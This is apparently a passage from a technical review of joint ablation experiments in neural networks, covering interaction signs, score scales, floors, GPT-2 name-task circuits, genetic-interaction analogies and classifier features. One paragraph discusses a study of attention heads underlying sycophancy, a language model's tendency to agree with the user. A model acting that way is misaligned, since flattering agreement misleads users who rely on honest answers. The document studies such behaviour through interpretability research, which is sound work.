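The confusion probably arises because adding nodes gives the opposite sign from removing them. If both nodes of the OR network start out ablated, restoring either one alone raises the score by 1, and so does restoring both. The joint gain is below the sum, so "redundant" is a natural name for it. In the AND network, restoring one node gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, which fits "synergy". Aghilar and colleagues use this convention. If the score is the negative of their loss, their signed difference for a pair equals the overlap, so their "synergy" is a subadditive result in an ablation experiment.

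This matters for the conclusions of Kendiukhov, who used the word for subadditive results. When he ablated features three at a time, he found almost no superadditive effects, and inferred that the network has no gates that require several features together. But such a gate, an AND gate, produces a subadditive result. If three features feed an AND gate whose output is 1, ablating any one of them lowers the output by 1, and so does ablating all three, so the joint drop is a third of the sum of the single drops. The lack of superadditive effects is evidence against features that can replace each other, but it is little evidence for or against AND gates.

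A shared path can also be mistaken for synergy. Aghilar and colleagues ablated all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in GPT-2 on the two-name task, and recorded the largest positive and largest negative difference for each pair. Among pairs with different roles, the strongest synergy was between induction heads and S-inhibition heads, which help to suppress the repeated name. It averaged 0.383, compared with 0.003 for redundancy, and they concluded that these heads cooperate. But Chen and colleagues found connections running from induction heads to S-inhibition heads, and such a shared path would also produce a positive difference. The score alone can't show how much of the 0.383 comes from cooperation and how much from the shared path.

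### The scale of the target score

Chen and colleagues built a toy network in which two heads each output 1 and a final function receives their sum, *x*. A small change to that function turns the network from an AND gate into an OR gate, while the heads contribute in the same way in both. The function is ReLU(*x* − 1) for the AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) for the OR gate, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

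This generalises. Suppose that two unconnected nodes contribute positive amounts *a* and *b* to a sum, and that the score is an increasing function *g* of that sum. Then

overlap = *g*(*a* + *b*) − *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*) + *g*(0)

If *g* is a straight line, the overlap is zero. If *g* curves upward, getting steeper as its input grows, the overlap is positive and the result is subadditive. If *g* curves downward, the result is superadditive. A researcher who converts the score to another scale applies such a function, and can create or remove an interaction without changing the network.

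The conversion from logits to probabilities is the most common case. With two classes, the probability of a class is the logistic function of its logit relative to the other class's, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Suppose that two ablations each lower the logit by 3 and together lower it by 6, so that they add exactly. The additivity ratio then depends on the scale and on where the logit started:

| Starting logit | Ratio in logits | Ratio in probability | Ratio in log probability |
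|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.72 | 3.57 |

From a logit of 0, the first ablation takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.05, so the second can lower it by at most another 0.05. From a logit of 4, the probability starts at 0.98, and one ablation lowers it only to 0.73, but both together lower it to 0.12. Measured in probabilities, the effects would look like a shared path when the classifier is uncertain about an image and like a backup when it is confident, although the two nodes act independently in both cases. Averaged over a mixed set of images, the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the separate drops could take almost any value between those of the two cases, including 1.

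Logits are usually the better choice, because the final layer computes them by adding up contributions. Even with logits, the joint effect can fall below the sum, because earlier layers apply nonlinear functions and two separate routes can pass through the same one before reaching the logit.

If ablating the upstream and downstream features together gives the same score as ablating the downstream features alone, the two scores are equal on any scale. The equality Δ_UD = Δ_D, which holds in a perfect chain, is therefore much more robust than an additivity ratio, although an AND gate also satisfies it.

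Geneticists have measured how much the choice of scale matters. Mani, StOnge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared four definitions that recent studies had used. Each predicts the growth rate of a double mutant from the growth rates of the single mutants, *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ, where 1 is the rate of the unmutated strain. A double mutant that grows faster than predicted has an "alleviating" interaction, which corresponds to a subadditive drop. The last column below gives the predictions for single mutants that grow at 0.6 and 0.5 of the normal rate:

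| Definition | Predicted growth of the double mutant | For 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | *W*ₓ + *W*ᵧ − 1 | 0.10 |
| Log | log₂[(2^*W*ₓ − 1)(2^*W*ᵧ − 1) + 1] | 0.28 |
| Product | *W*ₓ × *W*ᵧ | 0.30 |
| Min | the smaller of *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ | 0.50 |

If the double mutant grows at 0.3, the mutations alleviate each other by the Additive definition, don't interact by the Product definition, and make each other worse by the Min definition.

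Mani and colleagues reasoned that most pairs of genes have unrelated functions, so under a good definition of interaction, most pairs should not interact. They favoured Product and Log, which gave practically the same results for harmful mutations. They also tested whether alleviating pairs tended to share a specific function, using a yeast study of 26 genes related to DNA repair. Under the Product definition, 11 of 18 alleviating pairs shared one, compared with 16 of 26 under Additive and 1 of 6 under Min. This check is harder for neural networks because no one has an independent list of which features belong together.

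The choice of definition doesn't always matter. The four definitions agree if one of the mutations has no effect alone, and Mani and colleagues could not distinguish the definitions' results when both single mutants grew at more than 90 percent of the normal rate. *Genetic landscape of T cells identifies synthetic lethality for T-ALL* reports no material differences in outcome among the four kinds of definition. This suggests that scale is less of a concern for ablation when the drops are small. The formula for the overlap implies the same, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

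There may also be no single scale on which all independent pairs are additive. *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk* measured how pairs of gene deletions change the level of a stress-response protein in yeast. Deleting *Elp4* added a roughly constant amount to that level in most double mutants, while deleting *Eaf7* multiplied it by about 1.5. Taking logarithms would make the effect of *Eaf7* additive, but the effect of *Elp4* would no longer be. A model that gave each deletion both an additive and a multiplicative effect explained about 10 percent more of the variance than the simpler models.

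### Scores that have reached a floor

If a score has a minimum value, the joint drop can be smaller than the sum of the separate drops even when the two features are unconnected. Let *a* = *b* = 4 and *y* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 3), so the intact score is 5. Setting either feature to 0 lowers the score to 1, a drop of 4. Setting both to 0 would lower it to −3, but the score stops at 0, so the joint drop is 5 instead of 8. A chain with a bypass can give the same four scores (5, 1, 1 and 0), for example when *u* = 1, *d* = 3*u* + 1 and *y* = *d* + *u*.

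Mani and colleagues found this problem in the same yeast study, when the yeast grew with a DNA-damaging chemical. For 35 pairs, the single mutants' growth rates added up to less than 1, so the Additive definition predicted negative growth for the double mutant, which the method could not measure. All 35 double mutants grew, so all 35 counted as alleviating under the Additive definition, compared with 8 under the Product definition and none under Min.

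Probabilities can't fall below 0, accuracy has a floor near chance, and the share of changed predictions can't exceed 100 percent. If one ablation changes the prediction on 60 percent of images and another on 70 percent, the two together can't change 130 percent. *EFN-4/Ephrin converges with SAX-3/Robo, UNC-6/Netrin, and Heparan Sulfate Proteoglycan signaling*, a study of cell migration in roundworms, combines proportions with the formula *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂, which gives 88 percent here. This is the expected result if each ablation changes its share of images independently of the other, and an image that either one changes stays changed when both are applied. A joint effect of 88 percent is therefore not evidence of a shared path, even though it is well below the sum.

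A logit has no fixed minimum, but once ablation has removed most of the network's evidence for "car", the car logit may level off near its value for unrelated images. Comparing the car logit in the joint run with its value on images that contain no car would give a rough idea of how much further it could have fallen.

### Measures that ignore the sign

Suppose one node raises the score by 3, another lowers it by 2, and their effects add exactly. Ablating the first lowers the score by 3, ablating the second raises it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is zero. If a researcher records only the magnitudes 3, 2 and 1, the joint effect is a fifth of the sum of the separate effects, which looks strongly subadditive.

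Taking magnitudes before summing can make additive effects look subadditive but never superadditive, because the magnitude of a sum is at most the sum of the magnitudes, and the two are equal when all the signs agree. Kendiukhov calculated ratios this way, dividing the magnitude of the joint effect on a later feature by the sum of the magnitudes of the single effects. Some of the subadditivity he reports could therefore come from features that push the same later feature in opposite directions. His effect sizes are also in units of the standard deviation, so if the ablations alter the spread, the effect sizes may not add even when the average changes do.

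Squaring the effects can make an additive joint effect look larger or smaller than the sum. If the separate effects are 3 and 2 and the joint effect is 5, the squares are 9, 4 and 25, and 25 is nearly twice the sum of 9 and 4. If the separate effects are 3 and −2 and the joint effect is 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, and 1 is well below that sum.

The KL divergence is never negative and grows roughly with the square of a small change. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 0 and two ablations each lower it by 0.5. Each ablation alone produces a divergence of about 0.031, but together they produce 0.120, which is 1.94 times the sum, even though the changes in the logit add exactly. If one ablation lowers the logit by 0.5 and the other raises it by 0.5, the joint divergence is zero.

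*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares joint and summed KL divergences for attention heads involved in sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user. It describes three heads as redundant backups that can substitute for one another. For a group of ten heads, it reports joint-to-summed ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 on two kinds of sycophancy and takes them as a sign of dependencies between heads. But the ratios could also exceed 1 if the ten heads pushed the output the same way and their effects added exactly. The signed change in one logit difference would have been easier to interpret.

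### A shared path and a backup can cancel

An additive result does not prove independence either, because a subadditive and a superadditive mechanism can be present at once. For example, the chain from the previous section, with *u* = 3 and *d* = *u* + 2, could have a backup *r* = max(0, *u* − *d*), making the score *y* = *d* + *r*. In the intact network, *d* is 5, so the backup is 0 and the upstream node affects the score only through the downstream one.

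Ablating the upstream node leaves *d* = 2 and *r* = 0, so the score falls from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. Ablating the downstream node activates the backup, which supplies 3, so the score falls only to 3, a drop of 2. Ablating both leaves a score of 0, a drop of 5. The two single drops also add up to 5, so the overlap is zero.

Two parallel nodes that contribute 3 and 2 to the score would give the same scores in all four runs. In the network with the backup, the pure indirect effect is 3, as it was in the plain chain, and the two interaction components add up to −3. A slightly weaker backup would leave a small positive overlap, and the researcher might conclude that the nodes are almost independent. Trained networks do contain backups of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 as its test case.

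Geneticists also allow for more than one explanation of a combined effect. According to the roundworm study, an additive result can mean that two genes act in the same pathway or in unrelated ones. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* adds that a larger combined effect than expected, the usual sign of parallel pathways, does not rule out that the genes also share a pathway.

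The table lists the small networks from this section and the last, with other structures that can give a similar result.

| Structure | Δ_U, Δ_D, Δ_UD | Result | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chain (*d* = *u*) | 1, 1, 1 | Subadditive | AND gate; parallel nodes when one ablation already reaches the floor |
| AND gate or product, no connection | 1, 1, 1 | Subadditive | Perfect chain |
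| Chain with bypass | 4, 4, 5 | Subadditive | Parallel nodes with a floor |
| Parallel nodes with a floor | 4, 4, 5 | Subadditive | Chain with bypass |
| Parallel nodes, probability from a logit of 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 | Subadditive | Chain with bypass |
| Parallel nodes of opposite sign, magnitudes only | 3, 2, 1 | Subadditive | Any shared path, if only the ratio is known |
| Parallel nodes | 3, 2, 5 | Additive | Chain with a backup |
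| Chain with a backup | 3, 2, 5 | Additive | Parallel nodes |
| OR gate | 0, 0, 1 | Superadditive | Parallel nodes on a confident image, measured in probability |
| Parallel nodes, probability from a logit of 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.86 | Superadditive | Partial backup |
| Parallel nodes of the same sign, squared | 9, 4, 25 | Superadditive | Partial backup |
| Chain in which the later node erases the earlier one | 0, −3, 0 | Superadditive | OR gate, if only the sign of the interaction is known |

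## Joint ablations in language-model circuits

Researchers have studied a few circuits in trained language models closely enough to predict the sign of an interaction, although nobody can be certain of a model's wiring. The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It performs indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right name in a sentence.

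### The name task and its backup heads

The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The target score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2023 and sorted its 26 attention heads by function. Heads in the first seven layers detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) carry this information to the last position. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the primary name movers, then attend from that position to "Mary" and raise its logit.

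Wang and colleagues then ablated all three primary heads and looked for heads that now affected the score directly. They classified the eight that passed a threshold of 2 percent, all in layers 9 to 11, as backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the researchers set the outputs of these heads to zero and recorded the drops. The intact score was 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Interaction | Additivity ratio |
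|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 | 1.9 |

The effects of ablating a random set of the same size were roughly additive. From the first row alone, the primary heads would seem to account for about a tenth of the score and hardly interact with anything.

We can also treat the two groups as two nodes. Removing the primary heads lowers the score by 0.28, removing the backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. Removing the backups therefore lowers the score by 1.02 when the primary heads are already gone. The overlap is −0.72, so the effect is superadditive. This agrees with the known wiring, because the two groups write the same name to the output and can partly replace each other.

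Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect after they ablated attention layers and found that later layers partly compensated. In the intact model on the name task, the outputs of the primary heads add 2.52 directly to the score, those of the backups add 0.57, and those of the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. Ablating the primary heads raises the backups' contribution to 1.68 and the other heads' to 0.39, so the score falls only to 2.29. The other heads, which nobody had labelled as backups, therefore supply slightly more of the compensation (1.17) than the backups do (1.11).

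The researchers also removed the primary heads while holding the backups at their intact outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57. In the four-part decomposition of the upstream drop, this corresponds to a pure indirect effect of about −0.57, which is most of the overlap of −0.72. The correspondence is approximate because two of the backups are in layer 9 and cannot respond to any of the primary heads. The primary heads therefore act partly through the backups, by keeping the backups' contribution low. The result is superadditive even though this causal path connects the two groups.

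### Conditional co-ablation

A backup that does nothing in the intact network looks exactly like an irrelevant head if a researcher ablates heads one at a time. Conditional co-ablation is a search for such backups. The researcher first names a primary set *S*, and then ablates every other head *u* twice, once in the intact network and once with *S* already removed. The head's rating is the growth in the size of its effect:

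rating(*u*) = size(effect of *u* without *S*) − size(effect of *u* with *S* present)

The effect here is the change in all the model's logits. Its size is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A head that matters equally in both states gets a rating of zero, however important it is.

The method is closely related to the three-ablation experiment. For a set of heads *T*, let *I*(*T*) be the part of the joint effect that is left after subtracting the single effects and the interactions of all smaller subsets. The change in the effect of *u* is then

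effect of *u* without *S* − effect of *u* with *S* present = sum of *I*(*R* ∪ {*u*}) over all non-empty subsets *R* of *S*

If *S* is a single head, the sum has one term, the ordinary interaction. With three primary heads it has seven terms: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads. Two ablations of *u* give the exact total but not the separate terms, and terms of opposite sign can cancel. The rating also does not show whether the change helps or harms the right answer, so a high rating alone does not identify a helpful backup.

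The researchers tested whether the method could identify the eight documented backups among 141 candidate heads. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablations and 0.758 for ablations with the primary heads already removed. Most of the gain came from comparing the two states, with the primary heads intact and with them removed. A version that used only pairwise interactions reached 0.927, so higher-order interactions added little. However, only four of the eight highest-rated heads were documented backups.

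To test whether removing any three important heads would expose the same backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in their effect on the score, their effect on the whole output and their depth in the network. With these sets in place of *S*, the AUC was about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the primary heads in particular.

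The labels are a weaker point, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the same primary heads. To check for circularity, the researchers built a second list of five weakly contributing heads from the intact model alone, using what each head attends to and what it writes. Three of the five were documented backups. On this list, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. The method did less well outside this setting. Its ratings correlated positively with each head's share of the compensation in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of primary set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

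### Pairs in which one head feeds another

Backups are an unusual kind of downstream node. The ordinary case, in which an earlier head supplies information that a later one needs, appears in the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. They prove a decomposition like the one above for the target score. If *C* is the set of ablated components, then

joint drop of *C* = sum of the single drops + sum of xINT(*T*) over all subsets *T* of *C* with at least two members

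The term xINT is the cross-interaction. For two components *A* and *B* it is

xINT(*A*, *B*) = *Y*(*A*) + *Y*(*B*) − *Y*(*A*, *B*) − *Y*(∅)

where *Y* is the target score after ablating the components in brackets and *Y*(∅) is the intact score. In terms of drops, this is the interaction defined earlier, with the same sign, so a negative xINT means a subadditive result. Eleven heads have 2,036 cross-interactions, so the total of +0.63 for the primary and backup heads could contain many of each sign.

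In the name task, the four S-inhibition heads rely on nine earlier heads: three duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words, two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Pairing each S-inhibition head with each earlier head gives the 36 pairs mentioned earlier, whose interactions were all negative, as expected from how the heads are connected. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with the output it has on a similar prompt in which no name repeats, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts.

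The single drops from the same prompts give the fraction of each upstream drop that overlaps. The table gives these fractions for L8H6 (head 6 in layer 8), the S-inhibition head with the largest drop, 1.214.

| Upstream head | Kind | Δ_U | Overlap with L8H6 | Overlap ÷ Δ_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | 0.181 | 0.050 | 0.28 |
| L0H10 | Duplicate-token | 0.172 | 0.060 | 0.35 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 0.167 | 0.31 |
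| L2H2 | Previous-token | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.53 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.252 | 0.56 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.503 | 0.46 |
| L5H8 | Induction | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.82 |
| L5H9 | Induction | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.43 |
| L6H9 | Induction | 0.443 | 0.295 | 0.67 |

L5H5 has by far the largest overlap, but L5H8 loses the largest fraction of its effect when L8H6 is ablated. The smallest of the 36 interactions, −0.004, is between L2H2 and L7H3, an S-inhibition head like L8H6. It is about 7 percent of L2H2's small drop, so little of L2H2's effect depends on L7H3.

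None of the fractions is close to 1, which is unsurprising because each upstream head can reach the output through four S-inhibition heads. The fractions for those four shouldn't be added up, because they aren't shares of separate routes: for L5H8 they sum to 2.1. Measuring how much of L5H8's effect passes through the whole group would require ablating all four S-inhibition heads together. The negative interactions are consistent with the wiring, but an AND gate would also produce them, so the sign alone would not have established the wiring.

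Two other heads, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the correct name. They come after the S-inhibition heads, and their effect depends on those heads. Yet all eight interactions between the two groups are positive. Ablating L8H6 alone lowers the score by 1.214, and ablating L10H7 alone raises it by 1.249. The separate drops sum to −0.035, counting the rise as negative, and adding the interaction of +0.630 gives a joint drop of 0.595. When L8H6 is ablated, L10H7 lowers the score only about half as much.

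We would expect a positive sign from the way the heads are connected, given that L10H7 works against the right answer. L8H6 strengthens L10H7, which lowers the score, and this part of L8H6's effect disappears when L10H7 is ablated. A researcher who expected every upstream and downstream pair to be subadditive would have concluded that these heads act separately.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined the backup heads, whose behavior matched their label less consistently. Seven of the eight had a positive interaction with the three primary heads, but only four of these interactions exceeded 0.03. The largest by far was +0.596, for L11H2, a head that harms the right answer in the intact model and supports it once the primary heads are ablated. Three of the four backups that most resemble the primary heads had practically the same effect whether or not the primary heads were ablated. The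 replacement values may explain part of the difference from the zero-ablation results, but the label "backup" evidently covers heads that behave quite differently.

The sign of the interaction is even harder to predict for large groups. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68. The effects are strongly subadditive, with an interaction of −2.52, because the heads outside the circuit shift the score toward the right name when the circuit is present and toward the wrong one when it is absent. However, the two groups are interleaved across the layers, so neither is upstream of the other.

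### Comparing years

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the same test to another circuit in GPT-2 small. In the Greater-Than task, the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. The target score is the average logit of the two-digit endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest.

The relevant nodes are the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, of the first four layers. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues described them as a chain in which each MLP relies on all the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. If this description is right, the five connected pairs should interact negatively, and MLPs 1 and 2 should not interact unless something else links their effects. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts in which the starting year ends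 in 01.

| Pair | Connected in the published account? | Interaction | Sign as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | Yes | −0.286 | Yes |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | Yes | −0.391 | Yes |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | Yes | −0.361 | Yes |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | No | +0.216 | No, about 0 expected |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | Yes | −0.039 | Yes |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | Yes | +0.134 | No |

Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two MLPs' functions overlap, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. They draw the same conclusion about MLPs 2 and 3.

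The last pair is more instructive because MLP 3 is supposed to read from MLP 2. If the published account is right, the pair has both a shared path and some compensation, and the compensation is stronger. Slightly weaker compensation would have made the pair look independent, like the chain with a backup in the previous section. The published account may also be wrong about this connection. Hanna and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs together, so there is no earlier measurement that could settle the question. All six signs stayed the same when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from individual prompts as replacements.

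### Heads and MLPs in a larger model

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* studies the name task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Nobody had mapped this model's circuit, so the study searched for one separately on each of five pairs of names. It inserted activations from one prompt into another and kept up to six heads or MLPs that best restored the answer. Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each of these, the study set the first head and the first MLP to zero, separately and together.

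| Names | Earlier node | Later node | Size of interaction ÷ summed sizes of single drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | MLP | Head | 0.124 |
| Alice/Bob | MLP | Head | 0.327 |
| Sarah/Tom | Head | MLP | 0.066 |

In two of the three pairs, the MLP is in layer 22 or 23 and the head is in layer 25. The MLP is upstream in these pairs, so ablating the head cannot change what the MLP computes.

The table omits the interaction's sign, which the study states only for Sarah/Tom. For that pair, the interaction was −0.117 and both single drops were positive, so the result was slightly subadditive, with an additivity ratio of about 0.93. For the other two pairs, the interaction had the same sign as the sum of the single drops. None of the three results can be checked against known wiring, because the search identified important nodes but did not establish which of them feeds which.

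The study also looked for a rule that would predict the sign from the single drops, and found none. Its derivation explains why. Imagine fading out both nodes gradually, by fractions *t*₁ and *t*₂, and let *H*(*t*₁, *t*₂) be the target score. Then

interaction = −∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²*H*/∂*t*₁∂*t*₂ d*t*₁d*t*₂

The derivative depends on how much of the earlier node's removed output reaches the later node and on how the later node's contribution changes in response. That contribution can increase or decrease, and the score drops from ablating each node separately contain no information about the change.

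### Self-repair as a standing response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later "backup" components already oppose the earlier component in the intact model, and that ablating the earlier one merely releases them. On their account, the word "backup" wrongly suggests that these components wait until the earlier one fails.

They tested this with true and false statements that differ only in one asserted attribute. In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they first identified a core of one or two neurons that carries a little over half of the model's verdict. They then set the core to a series of values instead of simply removing it:

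*a*(*λ*) = *m* − (*λ*/2)Δ

Here *m* is a core neuron's average activation on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 1 the activation is unchanged, at 0 it is the same for both statements, and at −1 it has the value from the other statement.

An ordinary ablation applies a dose that the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on one statement and 4 on the other. Then *m* is 5 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −5, far beyond the other statement's value. If the activations were 6 and −6, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of 0. The same ablation can therefore remove the signal on one prompt and reverse it at several times its original strength on another.

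For each of 81 later neurons or other directions in the models' weights, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution to the verdict at several doses. Between −1 and 1, a straight line described the result well:

*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

The first term is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope *γ* measures how strongly the contribution follows the core. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 cases. It was positive in 16, which Ahmad and colleagues call relays, and negative in 52, which they call counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. A component that switched on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

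The slope corresponds fairly directly to the result of a joint ablation. As the dose falls, a relay contributes less, which corresponds to a subadditive result, and a counterweight contributes more, which corresponds to a superadditive one. The match is inexact because the replacement value for the later component also changes with the dose. Relays and counterweights are both downstream of the core and respond to it, so in these models the sign of the interaction would show whether a downstream component reinforces or opposes the core, but not whether the two are connected.

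In the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with the superadditive result for the primary and backup heads. An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also supports a proportional response, although the paper describes the backups as dormant. Weakening the primary heads in four equal steps raised the size of the backups' output to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its intact value, with no sign of a threshold.

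The evidence for a single explanation of self-repair is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that were connected to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for components in general. Many smooth responses look straight over a short range, and the measured response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Not every documented backup opposed the right answer in the intact model. L10H2 had a small positive effect there (0.05) and a larger one after the primary heads were removed (0.31). A negative slope can describe such a head, but "counterweight" is then as imprecise a name as "backup".

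Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on core neurons jointly. Three of their four models have two core neurons, in different layers, and dosing both changed the later components more than dosing either one alone. At low doses, the joint change exceeded the sum of the two separate changes. They attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is held fixed, which is the usual reason a joint effect exceeds the sum when two nodes carry the same information.

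## Feature ablations in classifiers and a cell model

No study seems to have ablated an upstream feature, a downstream feature and both in one classifier and reported all three drops. The measurements in GPT-2 and Qwen come close, but they concern attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser units than features. In image and text classifiers, researchers have mostly ablated one feature at a time or removed a whole group. The closest experiment on features is Kendiukhov's, which used Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. He ablated features from different layers separately and together, but measured the effect on later features instead of on a class score.

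### How far a classifier's score falls

Removing a single feature can have very little effect on a classifier's score. Sharma's aircraft classifier correctly identifies the family in 92.2 percent of test images. Sharma chose eight SAE features that looked meaningful, such as one for rear landing gear, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly. Removing a feature from the whole image lowered the logit of the true class by 0.098 on average. Removing it only from the position where it was strongest lowered the logit by 0.007, and removing a random feature made almost no difference.

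These two figures also indicate how widely the features spread. The classifier averages over positions, so the drop should be roughly proportional to the total amount of the feature removed. The whole-picture drop is 14 times the drop from removing the feature at its strongest position alone. No other position has more of the feature, so it must typically be active at 14 positions or more. The landing-gear feature probably responds to much besides landing gear, and Sharma found that it also activates around the engines.

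The eight features can't provide an upstream and downstream pair, because they all come from the same layer. It is also the last layer before the averaging, so little of the network remains in which two features could interact. Ablating two of them together should therefore lower the score by almost exactly the sum of their separate drops, whatever the features represent. Running the three-ablation experiment on this classifier would require a second SAE at an earlier layer and very precise measurements. If ablating an upstream feature lowers the score by 0.1, distinguishing a complete overlap from a half overlap means distinguishing 0.1 from 0.05. If the overlap varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty images would give a standard error of about 0.03, which is barely good enough.

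The BERT detector of AI-written text would be even harder to test this way because mean ablation barely affected it for most text generators, leaving almost no effect to divide between shared and separate routes.

Ablating an input can have a much larger effect, because it cuts off everything the network would have computed from it. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a classifier for jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in a particle accelerator. The classifier distinguishes jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones, and its inputs include several quantities for each pair of particles. Setting the logarithm of the pair's relative transverse momentum to zero changed the mean logit difference by 4.44, the largest change for any of these quantities. The paper states that a positive change means worse performance, yet it describes a change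 of +2.69 from removing another quantity as a slight improvement. These statements contradict each other, so calculating an interaction from such figures would first require establishing which sign means worse performance.

Removing a group of internal nodes can also greatly lower a classifier's accuracy. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for sets of connected neurons that together represent a visual concept. In vision transformers, removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random nodes. The paper uses logit drops for convolutional networks but accuracy for transformers, because layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, can hide a change in the logits that still alters the decision. Accuracy is a reasonable choice for a single comparison, but in the three-ablation experiment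 it would bring back the problem that accuracy can't fall much below chance, so the difference between two logits would be worth trying first.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) ran a similar test on three vision transformers. It derives a graph of concepts for each class from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads one layer and predicts what the network adds at several later ones. For 50 random ImageNet classes, the researchers took the ten upstream concepts with the largest weights in the graph and set each to its mean. Accuracy fell significantly in all three models. It fell less when they chose the ten concepts by the raw weights alone, or by how often concepts are active together. This is good evidence that the graph identifies upstream concepts that matter for the class. But ablating ten upstream concepts at once gives only their total effect,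 so it can't show whether they act through the downstream concepts the graph connects them to.

### Concept directions at two depths

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) ablates features at more than one depth, though in language models. For a given concept, the method finds one or more directions in the model's activations, each at its own layer. It also uses a different outcome, which is how well the model's activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it.

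In three models, there were 42 cases in which a concept had directions at several depths. In 37 of them, ablating only the shallower directions reduced the separation at the deepest direction's layer. Upstream features therefore usually influenced the downstream feature for the same concept, which is one of the two links that a shared path needs. The models differed in whether joint ablation had more effect than expected from the single ablations.

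In 40 of the 42 cases, the most effective single ablation was at the deepest direction. The paper warns against concluding that the concept is "really" located there, because it measures separation at the final layer, and ablating close to that layer leaves the model few layers in which to rebuild the concept. The same bias would affect a class score. If a network has more opportunity to compensate for an early ablation than for a late one, the upstream drop will tend to be small relative to the downstream drop. By the earlier algebra, the additivity ratio is then close to 1 even for a perfect chain.

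### Pairs and triplets in Geneformer

Geneformer represents a cell as a list of its active genes, ranked by expression relative to each gene's usual level. It has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and was trained on about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 features on each layer, using K562 cells, a line derived from a leukaemia patient. He labelled the features by comparing their associated genes to databases of biological pathways.

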